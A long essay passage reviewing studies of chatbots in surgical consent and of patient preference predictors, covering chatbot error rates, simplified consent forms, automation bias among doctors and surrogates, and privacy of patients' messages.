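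The trial did not test the men's knowledge of the operation. Those in the model group had a less negative view of their illness, but the questionnaire used to assess this mainly measures how threatening the illness seems. It includes a question about how well patients feel they understand their illness, but does not test whether they do. Lower anxiety is ambiguous too, because a model can calm patients with good answers that correct exaggerated fears or with vague ones. Removing the prostate often causes incontinence or erectile problems, and a man who fully understood this might well be more anxious than one who did not.

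A smaller trial in knee replacement had a similar result and a similar gap. In *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, doctors used GPT-4 to answer patients' questions and explained how the answers applied to each patient. Of 60 randomised patients, 55 completed the study. The ChatGPT group was less anxious both after the consent conversation (10.5 against 12.8, again out of 21) and five days after surgery.

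### Whether patients understand more

Dababneh and colleagues found 33 studies of AI in informed consent, but only five involved a system that took part in the consent process with the patient. One was a trial by Aydin and colleagues in coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who could ask GPT-3 questions understood the risks significantly better than those whose doctor led the process in the usual way, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. In the British survey, satisfaction differed even though the information was identical. Hospitals therefore can't tell whether patients understand by asking how satisfied they are.

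Another of the five, a trial by Chung and colleagues, compared men considering a vasectomy who used ChatGPT before their appointment with men who had only the appointment. Clinicians rated the ChatGPT group's understanding of the procedure higher, at 8.8 against 6.7, and that group's consultations were about three minutes shorter. But nobody tested the patients, and a man who arrives with the right vocabulary and few questions may impress a busy clinician without having understood much.

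Other studies rely on self-reports. After a simulated consultation with GPT-4 about a tonsillectomy, 86% of participants found the information clear and 71% felt sufficiently informed, though only 57% felt respected. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* cites a study in which more than 80% of participants said they understood cancer-trial consent forms better after reading GPT-4's summaries. They may have been right, but self-reports can't identify patients who wrongly believe they have understood. Those patients matter most here because they have no reason to ask another question.

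The evidence is much stronger for older digital tools with fixed content. Koliou and colleagues cite a review in which 11 of 13 interactive digital tools improved patients' comprehension, as did all three methods in which a person talked with patients and then tested them or asked them to explain the information back. Chatbot trials have so far mostly used a doctor's ordinary explanation as the comparison. A hospital choosing software needs a trial that instead gives some patients an approved interactive guide and others a chatbot, then gives both groups the same test a week later. The chatbot might do better because it can answer unexpected questions, or worse because, unlike the guide, it can make things up.

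### Errors that patients do not notice

*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) reports error counts from real consent consultations with 36 patients awaiting a hip replacement at the Charité hospital in Berlin. A doctor first explained the operation and its risks. Twelve patients then put their questions to the doctor. For another 12, the doctor typed the questions into ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and read the answers aloud word for word. For the last 12, the doctor did the same, but the researchers had given ChatGPT a detailed document from the hospital and told it to use nothing else. The researchers filled the groups in order of arrival, so differences between them could reflect which patients came when.

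Of ordinary ChatGPT's 39 answers, 15 (38%) contained something wrong or misleading. With the hospital's document, 5 of 52 answers (10%) did, and the average length fell from 283 words to 91. Of the 20 faulty answers in the two groups, the researchers rated 8 as mild, such as outdated advice about sleeping with a pillow between the legs. They rated 9 as moderate, because they could confuse or unsettle a patient, and 3 as alarming. One alarming answer, about a dislocated hip, put the X-ray after the joint had been moved back into place, although doctors need one beforehand to rule out a fracture.

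Four of the five errors the model still made when it had the document were in answers to questions the document did not cover. The model should have declined to answer these and passed them on. Even so, a 10% error rate is high for a long conversation. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, a patient who asked 13 questions, the average among the men in Shanghai, would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Current models probably make fewer errors than GPT-4o, but a hospital would need to test that on its own patients' questions.

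Patients did not seem to notice the errors. They rated their satisfaction after the chatbot answered but before the doctor corrected its mistakes. More than a third of ordinary ChatGPT's answers contained errors, yet the patients who used it were no less satisfied than before. In Berlin the doctor was in the room to correct the mistakes, but the same patients might have gone on believing them if they had used the chatbot at home.

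A chatbot may also omit risks because patients don't ask about them. Only 8 of the 91 questions that patients asked the chatbot concerned complications, possibly because the doctor had already explained the risks. Even so, this supports the case for covering complications in fixed content instead of waiting for patients to ask.

Conversational models can also get local arrangements wrong. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence communication platform for racial biases*, Balas, Bowling and Shakhnazaryan (2026) examined a system that educates people before genetic testing for prostate cancer and found inaccuracies in 32% of its responses, mostly about sample collection, cost and insurance. These errors are less dangerous than misstating a surgical risk, but wrong information about cost can matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to have a test.

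### Consent forms that a model has rewritten

Hospitals could use a model only to simplify their consent forms rather than to talk with patients, and a clinician could check each form once before any patient sees it. Many forms are too hard to read. Koliou and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 simplified forms from 15 academic medical centres, lowering the reading level from a university student's to a 14-year-old's.

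Easier text can leave out information that patients need. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, asked GPT-4o to rewrite the liver surgery consent forms of seven South Korean hospitals at a level suited to a first-year middle-school student, while keeping all essential information. The new forms were about a quarter shorter, and the average sentence fell from 15 words to 9. Liver surgeons who did not know which version they were reading scored both. The average score for describing risks fell from 2.29 to 1.92, and the score for overall impression fell from 2.21 to 1.71.

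Neither decline was statistically significant in a simple before-and-after comparison of the seven forms, but both were once the analysis allowed for differences between hospitals and between raters. The form whose risk score fell most still listed most of the complications, including liver failure, but gave less detail about how serious they were, what they could lead to and how doctors would treat them.

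Surgeons may not be the best judges of how much detail patients need, and some may have marked the new versions down for sounding unprofessional. One hospital's risk section scored higher after the rewrite, so rewriting may improve a poor form. Only a test with patients could settle whether they learn more from a complete text they partly understand or a less detailed one they fully understand. None of the form-rewriting studies that Koliou and colleagues reviewed showed that patients understood more.

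### Whether a stated preference changes the advice

The fear that models could steer patients concerns advice about which treatment to choose. Basu found that four models had different default leanings when giving such advice. In that pilot, each model was given a cancer case and a heart case 13 times, once with no stated preference and 12 times with a sentence from the patient, such as one beginning "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The sentences took both sides of six issues: length against quality of life, risk, cost, natural against conventional treatment, how demanding a treatment plan the patient could manage, and how much of the decision she wanted to make herself.

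The average shift was small partly because of how Basu calculated it. Four of the 12 sentences, those about demanding plans and making one's own decisions, gave a model no particular reason to recommend more or less aggressive treatment. The scale also ran only from 1 to 5, so a model with a cautious default of 2 could drop by at most one point.

The results for individual preferences look better. When the patient wanted to live as long as possible despite side effects, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro moved up by two points, and Basu's figures imply that all four models ended at about 4. The models agreed less when the patient put quality of life first. DeepSeek-R1 dropped to about 1 and GPT-5.2 only to about 2.5, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 2. Preferences about cost had much less effect than those about risk or length of life. When a model failed to move in the expected direction, it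 usually did not move at all.

Basu then tried six remedies on GPT-5.2, using only the heart case. Two of them each raised the number of preferences that moved the model's rating in the expected direction from four out of eight to five. One made the model score each treatment against the patient's values, and the other made it state its own default leaning first. Two more, giving worked examples and asking what it would recommend to a patient with the opposite values, produced larger shifts but no more in the expected direction. Telling the model to list the patient's values before answering made the shifts slightly smaller. The sixth remedy sent the recommendation to a second model acting as an ethics auditor, but this could not have helped because the auditor's comments were not used to revise the recommendation. None of the differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising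 with one case and 13 answers per remedy.

This suggests that a model's default is most likely to steer patients who have no settled preference to state, like the man with slow-growing prostate cancer. Patients who state a firm preference seem better protected, at least when it concerns risk or length of life. But the models in Basu's study advised physicians, so the study cannot show how much any leaning would affect a patient's choice.

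### Pressure, doubtful capacity and silent misunderstanding

Researchers have mostly tested these systems on patients whose consent is fairly straightforward. The Fudan University trial excluded men diagnosed with cognitive dysfunction or severe mental illness, a category that included depression, anxiety disorders and insomnia. It also excluded anyone who needed surgery within 72 hours. Donner and colleagues excluded patients whose cognitive or psychiatric condition would have prevented them from consenting to the study. These exclusions are sensible in an early trial, but they leave the systems untested on emergency patients and people with early dementia.

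None of these trials measured whether a model could recognise that a patient was under pressure from relatives, lacked capacity or had misunderstood without saying so. In Shanghai and Berlin a doctor also spoke with every patient, so the model never had to detect these problems. Koliou and colleagues point out that correctly explaining the operation back does not show that a patient has capacity or is choosing freely. Jane might describe a tubal ligation perfectly while her partner sits beside her and tells her what to type. Misunderstanding is also difficult to catch because someone who assumes that a surgeon can easily reverse the operation will not ask whether it is permanent.

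Researchers could test this with actors. One would play a woman whose partner dictates her answers, another a patient who believes the operation is reversible, and a third a patient who agrees with everything and remembers none of it. Others would play patients with no hidden problem. The actors would go through the consent process with the app or with a junior doctor, and a surgeon would read the app's transcripts. The study would record how often the app, the junior doctors and the surgeon each noticed a problem, and how often each raised a false alarm.

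False alarms matter because serious pressure is probably uncommon. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 patients are under pressure, and that an app flags 80% of them along with 10% of everyone else. It would flag 16 patients who were under pressure and 98 who were not. A surgeon would have to take every warning seriously even though about six in seven were false.

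## Does a human with the final say really decide?

A warning that Jane is under pressure, or a prediction about S, matters only if someone acts on it. Proponents of the P4 answer many worries about its mistakes by saying that relatives and clinicians would still make the decision. This is reassuring only if they would reject bad predictions and accept good ones. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no such tool has yet succeeded in clinical practice, so the evidence comes from interviews, surveys, one small experiment with surrogates, and trials of doctors using AI for other tasks.

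### Different jobs for the human

Having the final say can mean several things. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the P4's proponents, told Kusterbeck that surrogates and doctors could consult a prediction and give it "some weight". S's mother, for example, would consider it alongside her own memories. In a stricter version, she would write down what she thinks S would want before seeing the prediction, so that everyone could tell whether it changed her mind.

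A surrogate has less to do if she only holds a veto, because the team follows the prediction unless she objects. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, suggest this weak default, as Rid and Wendler had before them. A surrogate who has no idea what the patient wanted could let the prediction stand, which might spare her some of the burden, and one who feels sure could choose differently. The weakness is that silence counts as agreement, and a relative may stay silent because she is exhausted or thinks it is not her place to object.

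A family could also use the prediction to settle a dispute. Suppose S's husband and mother are equally good judges of what she wanted, make their mistakes independently, and initially had no reason to favour either answer. If they disagree, their opinions cancel out, leaving only the model's prediction. Even if the model were right only 70% of the time, its prediction would determine the decision, no matter who announced it.

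The "human in the loop" may be the patient's husband of forty years. When a patient has no surrogate, however, the human is a doctor or an appointed guardian who may never have met her while she could speak for herself. These patients could gain a good deal from a P4, but the doctor would have no personal knowledge of the patient to compare with the prediction.

### The case for putting the system above the family

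Before the P4 proposal, Hubbard and Greenblum (2020) argued in *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence* that Lamanna and Byrne's autonomy algorithm, rather than relatives, should have "sole decision-making authority" for some adults who have lost capacity. The algorithm would have this authority only if the patient had named no surrogate and left no directive about the treatment, and if her data revealed values relevant to it.

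Hubbard and Greenblum start from the reasons for asking relatives. Doctors turn to a daughter because she presumably knows her father well and wants to do what he would have wanted. If an algorithm does better on both counts, the same reasons favour the algorithm. They cite a study in which an algorithm judged aspects of a person's personality better than friends did, using 70 of the person's Facebook likes. It needed 150 likes to do better than relatives and 300 to do better than a spouse. On motives, they point out that many surrogates are anxious or depressed and have trouble separating the patient's preferences from their own.

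Some people would reply that families have a right to decide because of their relationship with the patient. Hubbard and Greenblum answer that nobody would let a family overrule a patient with capacity on those grounds, so the relationship cannot justify overruling an accurate prediction of her wishes either. But this treats the prediction as if it were her choice. A son may have no right to override his mother's refusal and still have a claim to be the one who works out her wishes when she never stated them.

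The argument from accuracy is harder to dismiss. If relatives have authority only because they know the patient, there seems little reason for them to keep it once something else predicts her wishes much better. But knowing a patient's personality is far from knowing which treatments she would want. Hubbard and Greenblum connect the two through a study of men with prostate cancer in which, for example, more neurotic men were less keen on palliative care. This association does not show that an algorithm could predict what a particular man would choose. Hubbard and Greenblum also acknowledge that a company might bias its algorithm towards expensive treatments, so an algorithm free of the family's mixed motives could still reflect the company's.

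Hubbard and Greenblum qualify their proposal. Patients could opt out, regulators would oversee the algorithm, and hospitals would start by using it alongside relatives. They add in a footnote that relatives who disagreed would have to provide evidence. Somebody would have to judge that evidence, so a human would presumably still decide the contested cases.

Many patients may not want an algorithm to overrule their families. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2016 survey by Wendler and colleagues in which patients preferred the surrogate's prediction when the surrogate and the algorithm disagreed. This is a problem for a proposal meant to give patients what they would have chosen.

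### What the people around a patient know

Cordeiro and Kirjanenko (2025), in *Keeping the humans in the loop*, describe a patient whose data would mislead a model. Stephan, a middle-aged immigrant with diabetes, arrives at hospital with sepsis from a foot ulcer. He is too confused to decide for himself, and his doctor is considering amputation. When he was diagnosed with diabetes 17 years ago, he wrote online that he would rather be dead than blind or immobile. He stopped communicating online five years ago and has since confided in his support worker, Emily, who has kept him informed about advances in prosthetics. The birth of his first grandchild two years ago gave him new purpose.

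A P4 trained on Stephan's emails and posts might well predict that he would refuse the amputation. Emily could explain why that prediction was out of date, but a hospital that spoke only to Stephan's next of kin might never hear from her. Cordeiro and Kirjanenko conclude that human surrogates remain necessary. As Earp and colleagues summarise their argument, people close to a patient sometimes understand his values better than a model could, and doctors who relied on a P4 without consulting them might become more paternalistic. Cordeiro and Kirjanenko would therefore widen the conversation to include relatives, close friends and support workers.

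The case also shows why average accuracy cannot settle who should decide. Suppose a model is right 81.7% of the time, the figure from the small study by Thiha and colleagues. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that in one case in ten somebody has recent, direct knowledge of the patient's wishes and is right 95% of the time. Following that person in those cases and the model in the rest would raise overall accuracy only to about 83%. But for the patients in those cases, like Stephan, the error rate would fall from 18% to 5%. The benefit to them could be larger, because a model trained on old posts would probably do worse than its average on people who had changed.

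This works only if relatives can tell when they have such knowledge, and feeling confident is poor evidence that they do. Howard and colleagues note that even surrogates who have known a patient for decades are often mistaken about which treatments she would want. "He asked me about prosthetic legs last month" is a much better reason for overruling a model than "I know my brother".

### A prediction that is hard to refuse

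Starke and Jox doubt that Emily's objection would have much influence once a model had proved more accurate than people like her. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, they call it unrealistic to expect surrogates to be "able and allowed" to disregard such a model, and conclude that the P4 would in effect decide. Being allowed to disregard it doesn't guarantee being able to, since a hospital could give relatives every right to disagree and they might still find it too hard.

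Starke and Jox also think many people would be glad to hand over the decision. Nobody can check afterwards whether an end-of-life decision was right, so the people who made it have to live with not knowing. Letting a machine decide offers relief from that uncertainty, and Starke and Jox expect this to be more tempting if developers describe the machine as the patient's digital twin.

*Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the pressure on surrogates with the case of Ms P, who has spent almost a week on a ventilator with sepsis. She has brain damage and her kidneys are failing. Her children do not think dialysis would benefit her, but a P4 predicts that she would want it. They must work out whether her Facebook posts from three years ago apply to her present condition. Their mother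 liked to present a happy image to her friends, and they may have seen her quality of life decline since then.

Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues give two reasons why the prediction might decide the matter anyway. Clinicians might feel bound by it, because courts have ranked substituted judgment above best interests and a P4 could look like the purest form of substituted judgment. A direct, numerical answer is also attractive to people facing a painful choice. The family might then struggle to argue that dialysis was no longer good for their mother. Rahimzadeh, another critic, worries that relatives who disagreed with a P4 would face a heavier burden of proof.

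Earp and colleagues reply that this burden already exists, since families and clinicians often disagree and each side has to give reasons. They add that a family could choose not to consider the P4's output. This reply is only partly convincing. At present, Ms P's children may have to defer to the doctors about her kidneys, but they are the authorities on what she was like. A P4 would open that to challenge too. The children can also realistically ignore its output only before they hear it. Once they know that their mother probably wanted dialysis, refusing it will feel different, even if the rules still allow them to.

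A surrogate may sometimes need a prediction that is hard to resist. Earp and colleagues mention adults who have always deferred to an authoritarian parent and suddenly have to make decisions for that parent. A P4 might help them accept their new role, but it could also just give them a new authority to defer to. Only studies of real families could show which happens more often.

Riddle argues that if a P4 is valuable because it does not panic or reason badly under stress, as people do, then clinicians who can overrule it will bring those errors back. Removing the clinicians would avoid this, but would also remove abilities that only they have. Earp and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. They argue that human involvement might reduce the benefits of full automation, but a P4 could still add enough to be worth having. They are right that Riddle's two options are not the only ones. How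 much of the benefit remains is an empirical question, and the first figures for surrogates are not encouraging.

### What surrogates and doctors say they want

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 Americans who had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. The interviews were about the statistical PPP, not a model trained on one patient's records. Twenty-one would moderately or strongly support its use if it made surrogates more accurate. Some saw it as a starting point for their own thinking, or as a reminder to decide as the patient would. A woman who made decisions for her husband of more than 60 years said it might be reassuring to know "you're not alone in this mess".

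Of the 26 participants, 24 thought the surrogate should decide whether and how to use the predictor. They reasoned that surrogates are responsible for the decision and should therefore have authority over how to make it. One very enthusiastic participant still worried that compulsory use could take power away from surrogates and patients. Five feared that hospitals might use the predictor to deny patients expensive care.

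These views conflict with what patients want. Howard and colleagues cite research in which most patients cared more about an accurate method than about sparing their relatives stress. A woman might therefore want doctors to use a predictor that her husband would refuse. Howard and colleagues leave open whose wishes should prevail, but they recommend that patients and surrogates discuss the question in advance, and that a patient who cannot reach agreement consider naming someone else. This is good advice, but only a minority of patients plan ahead.

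They also point out that feeling sure about a patient's wishes protects surrogates from distress, even though some of them are wrong about those wishes. A predictor that contradicted a confident wife might lead to a better decision but leave her doubting it for years. The participants volunteered through clinicians who knew them, and they were imagining a tool that did not exist, so support for a PPP may be weaker than 21 out of 26 suggests.

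Doctors seem more sceptical. Benzinger and colleagues surveyed 200 anaesthetists and 200 internists in Germany about AI that predicts patients' preferences. In an open question about the risks, 146 mentioned a loss of humanity in the decision, 55 mentioned over-reliance, especially by inexperienced doctors, and 46 mentioned wrong predictions. Only three saw no risks. More than 70% fully agreed that they would want to retrace how the algorithm reached its conclusion. The researchers recruited online, so their sample may have been more comfortable with technology than German doctors generally.

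Speed was the benefit these doctors mentioned most often (122 of them). But one respondent valued ethics consultations because they make the team and the relatives pause and ask whether the treatment is good and meaningful, and what the patient wants. A predictor that saved time by removing that pause would make it less likely that anyone noticed a mistake.

### Following bad advice

Several experiments have tested how doctors respond to wrong advice, though all concerned diagnosis rather than patients' wishes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately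 put errors in three of the six recommendations.

Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases would be about 28 points if the errors did not affect the other three. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The doctors given flawed recommendations scored lower even though they had been trained to judge the model's advice and were free to ignore it.

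The trial does not show how much of the gap was due to over-reliance, because the comparison group had correct advice on the same cases. A doctor in the other group who rightly ignored ChatGPT would still have lacked that help. A comparison with doctors working unaided would separate the effect of over-reliance from that of missing correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation that included this comparison. Its 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice.

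An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues comes closer to what Starke and Jox predict, because the radiologists had first seen the system be right. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

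Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, more than half of the experts' ratings were still wrong. The experts could check the suggestion against the mammogram, whereas a family has nothing comparable to check a prediction against. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, which suggests that the danger could be greater with a P4. But relatives care about the patient and often have firm opinions, so they may defer less readily than a radiologist reading a stranger's scan.

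### Ignoring good advice

People also fail to use advice that would have helped them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this with 50 American doctors in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, and *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports the results. Doctors who could use a language model as well as their usual resources had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model may have distrusted its answers, or may not have known how to get good ones.

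Surrogates did something similar in the study by Thiha and colleagues, where they predicted 55.0% of patients' choices unaided and 61.7% with help from a model that was right 81.7% of the time. A simple illustration shows how little of the model's advantage they kept. Suppose the surrogates followed the model in a fraction f of cases, chosen without regard to whether it was right, and kept their own answers in the rest. Their accuracy would then be

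0.550 + f × (0.817 − 0.550)

This equals 61.7% when f is 0.25, so the surrogates did about as well as if they had followed the model on a random quarter of the choices.

Suppose instead that a surrogate always knew which of the two to trust, and that her mistakes and the model's were independent. She would be wrong only when both were wrong, so her accuracy would be

1 − (1 − 0.550) × (1 − 0.817) ≈ 0.92

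Nobody could achieve this in practice, partly because real mistakes overlap, but it shows what oversight could add at best. On the same assumption, the study's 60 choices would divide roughly as follows:

| Who was right | Choices out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Both the surrogate and the model | 27 |
| Only the model | 22 |
| Only the surrogate | 6 |
| Neither | 5 |

Following the model every time would give 49 correct answers, and a human who corrected only its mistakes could raise that to as many as 55. The assisted surrogates got 37, which is 12 fewer than the model alone. For Riddle's dilemma, this means most of the benefit of automation can disappear when people have the final say.

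The surrogates' total of 37 correct answers, a gain of four, could have come from very different behaviour. They might have accepted the model's advice in 4 of the 22 cases where only it was right and in none of the 6 where only they were right, which would show excellent judgment but far too much caution. Or they might have accepted it in 10 of the 22 and in all 6, which would mean they followed all the bad advice that contradicted them and still ignored most of the good. Researchers should therefore report how often people follow advice when it is right and when it is wrong, as well as their final accuracy.

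The result comes from only 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, so the true figures could be quite different. Even so, it does not fit the prediction that an accurate model will decide in practice. Starke and Jox were writing about a model whose superiority was already established, and surrogates might defer more to one that had been right for years. Hubbard and Greenblum could cite this result in their favour, since by these figures the patients would have done best if nobody could have overruled the model. But they would need much stronger evidence than 60 choices, and Stephan would still need someone who could object.

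### What would make the final say real

A rule that a human must approve every decision would not stop people from approving a prediction without thinking or rejecting it out of habit. The conditions in which people use the prediction matter more than the rule.

S's family should have the chance to decline a prediction before anyone produces one, because they cannot forget it afterwards. If S had asked for a P4, the family should have a strong reason for not consulting it, but they could still disagree with its prediction. Earp and colleagues also want families to receive counselling about how the P4 works and how much its output should count. A family that wants to use it as a tiebreaker should agree to that in advance, because otherwise the losing side will find reasons to reject it.

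Each relative should then write down, separately, what they think S would want, how sure they are and why. In the Singapore workshops, participants chose first and still endorsed nine recommendations that contradicted their choices. Judging first makes a prediction's influence visible but does not prevent it. It could also make surrogates cling to their first answer, which would be harmful if they already ignore too much good advice. Researchers could settle this by randomly varying whether surrogates see the prediction before or after giving their own.

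People also need help telling good predictions from bad ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

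This is promising for an app that explains operations, because other models can check its statements against medical knowledge. It would work less well for a P4, since three general models have no information about S beyond her records. A more useful warning would describe the evidence behind the prediction. Stephan's doctor would learn more from "nothing he wrote in the past five years was available" than from "78% likely to refuse".

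The family should see the passages that support a prediction and any that point the other way, because a single striking quotation could make a wrong prediction very persuasive. Passages from S's own emails are still safer than an explanation that the model composes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

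Whoever makes the decision should record their reasons, whether or not they follow the prediction. If only people who disagreed had to explain themselves, agreeing would be easier, and the hospital would have created the burden of proof that Rahimzadeh fears. If families almost never reject a prediction, the recorded reasons should also help the hospital tell whether the model is excellent or the families have stopped thinking about its predictions.

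Patients without a surrogate need someone other than their treating doctor to do this work, because the doctor may be busy and doesn't know them personally. An ethics consultant could read the sources, look for people who knew the patient, and make the best case against the prediction before anyone acted on it. In the survey by Benzinger and colleagues, 81.8% of the German doctors said their hospital offered ethics support, which means many hospitals there already have someone who could do this.

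All of this takes time. S's family have had six months and can wait another week. Ms P's children have much less time, but her doctors could start dialysis and agree to review it after a few days, since they can stop it later but cannot undo her death. Stephan's doctor cannot reverse an amputation or safely wait long for an answer. If there is an hour to spare, telephoning Emily is probably the best use of it.

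## Whose data and whose values stand for the patient?

Emily could correct a prediction about Stephan because he had chosen to confide in her. A developer building a P4 for S would have to open messages she wrote to other people, though she never chose to confide in a hospital. Critics doubt that anyone has the right to read them, or that they would show what she valued. They also worry about the influence of other patients' records, which is greatest when a model has little material from the patient herself.

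### Permission to read a patient's messages

Berger, who commented on the original proposal, asked who should have access to a patient's texts and personal emails, and whether wanting to serve the patient justifies searching "the depths of the patient's digital self". Earp and colleagues answer that people would ideally give permission before losing capacity. They argue that a right to privacy includes a right to share one's own data.

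Nobody asked S whether her data could be used for a P4. Earp and colleagues list four options for patients like her, and each has a drawback for S. Her husband could consent on her behalf, but he might then read what she told her parents about him. The developer could use only public material, which would protect her correspondence but limit the model to what she wrote for an audience. The developer could go ahead without anyone's consent, which is hard to defend when there are relatives to ask. Or the hospital could decide against a P4, which would keep her messages private but may leave her on a feeding tube she would have hated. Many people would give up some privacy to avoid that. The best compromise for S is probably a search that her husband and parents both agree to, carried out by someone outside the family and limited to passages about illness, care and death.

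Even S's permission would not cover the people who wrote to her. A friend may have told her about a miscarriage, or a colleague about his drinking, and S's right to share her data does not include a right to share their secrets. Developers would delete other people's words anyway, but S's replies might still mention the miscarriage. Deleting the other half of a conversation can also make S's replies impossible to interpret. "God, me neither" is a strong statement if a friend had just written that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, but it means nothing without the friend's message. Somebody therefore has to read both sides before deciding what to keep. Relatives do something similar when they repeat an old conversation to a doctor, but they can leave out the private details.

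Earp and colleagues suggest running a freely downloadable model on local computers to keep the data away from outside companies. But S might care more about what her mother-in-law finds out, and running the model locally doesn't stop the people around her bed from asking it questions. A fine-tuned model can repeat passages it has memorised. It can also invent an answer to a question about her marriage, which could hurt her family as much as the truth. A hospital could reduce both risks by accepting only set questions about treatment. Showing relatives the messages themselves, as Marchegiani's Retriever would, gives up more privacy but avoids invented answers.

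### A model that outlives the patient

If the family stops the feeding and S dies, the hospital will still have a model that writes like her. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, asks whether such a model belongs to the patient, her family or the institution, and whether its statements could be morally binding after her death. This could come up within hours if doctors want to know whether she would have donated her organs. Her death should not make the model's answers more binding, because they would still be estimates rather than decisions she had made.

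Some bereaved people already use AI to talk to the dead. *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges* (Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby, 2025) describes Sun Kai, who speaks every day to an AI avatar of his dead mother, and a company that sells what it calls a "resurrection" service. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (Iglesias, Earp and colleagues, 2025) considers whether a model fine-tuned on one person's data could extend that person's existence.

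S's parents might find comfort in such a model. They might also spend years asking it whether they had let her die too soon, and get a different answer whenever they changed the wording. A patient who agrees to let a model predict her medical choices has not agreed to let it speak as her in conversation. Hospitals should therefore delete the model once the decision and any dispute about it are over, unless the patient asked them to keep it. They would still need to keep the prediction and the passages it was based on, so that others could review what happened.

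Ahmad expects that AI surrogates may one day talk to families in the patient's own style. This could console families but also manipulate them, which Ahmad suggests may be a reason not to give such systems a human persona. That seems right even while the patient is alive, because S's mother would find it much harder to disagree with a machine that wrote "Mum, please let me go" than with one that reported a probability.

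### Whether the data show the real person

Permission would not make the material reliable. Rahimzadeh writes that many people post only the version of their life they want others to see, and Ballantyne and Style also describe social media posts as curated. Gligorov and Randall add that people adjust what they say in public because they fear reprimand and judgment. A larger archive would not correct these distortions. If S always sounded cheerful online, a model given 5,000 posts would be as wrong about S as one given 50, and probably more confident.

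Earp and colleagues reply that people also present themselves selectively when they plan their care. In front of her doctor or daughter, a patient may stress her faith or her devotion to her family and play down how much she values her freedom. This is a fair point, and it also applies to the questionnaires that would train other versions of the P4. But a patient in a planning interview has more reason to be accurate than someone captioning a holiday photo, because she knows that she is talking about her own treatment and that doctors may act on her answer. The doctor can also ask her what she means.

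They also cite research suggesting that some people reveal more of themselves online than in person. Facebook users who felt able to express their "true self" there posted more often and more personally, so a developer might be able to tell from posting habits whose archives to trust. That is worth testing, but the research relied on how people felt about their own posts and does not show that the posts would predict a choice about a ventilator. Some of the most frequent posters may also be the most practised at managing their public image.

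The better reply is that developers could build a P4 from health questionnaires, structured interviews and medical records instead of social media. Another suggested source is transcripts of consultations, but Mertes worries that recording would make patients less candid. Earp and colleagues would record only patients who had agreed after a detailed discussion. That removes the secrecy, but a patient who knows that her words will train a model may still hold back things she would otherwise have told her doctor.

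Rzepiński and colleagues object that text also leaves out hand gestures and facial expressions. Developers could in principle train a model on video, but S's family probably has clips of her at birthdays and none at her grandmother's bedside, where her husband saw her face. For most patients, only the people who remember this kind of evidence will be able to provide it.

A sincere message can mislead too. In the hypothetical P4 result, S had written that the family of a colleague in a coma gave up too soon. She may have believed this and still have wanted something different for herself, since people do not always choose for themselves what they would choose for others.

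### Records that describe the hospital's view

Ahmad objects that medical records capture the perspective of the institution, though they may seem safer than social media posts because patients did not write them to impress anyone. Staff write records in the hospital's categories, and often record the preferences of marginalised patients poorly. For example, they write "non-compliance" when a patient did not follow advice, which leaves out why she didn't.

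The main example is the do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, a doctor's instruction that staff should not try to restart a patient's heart if it stops. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have one. Ahmad attributes this partly to cultural differences in what people want and partly to a long history of mistrust. Because the orders don't show which patients wanted one, a model trained on them could not separate these two causes and would learn only that being Black predicts not having an order.

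Ahmad proposes that staff record with each order who started the conversation, in which language, and whether an interpreter or relatives were present. A developer could then give less weight to an order based on a grandson's hurried translation, but would still not know the wishes of a patient whom nobody had asked.

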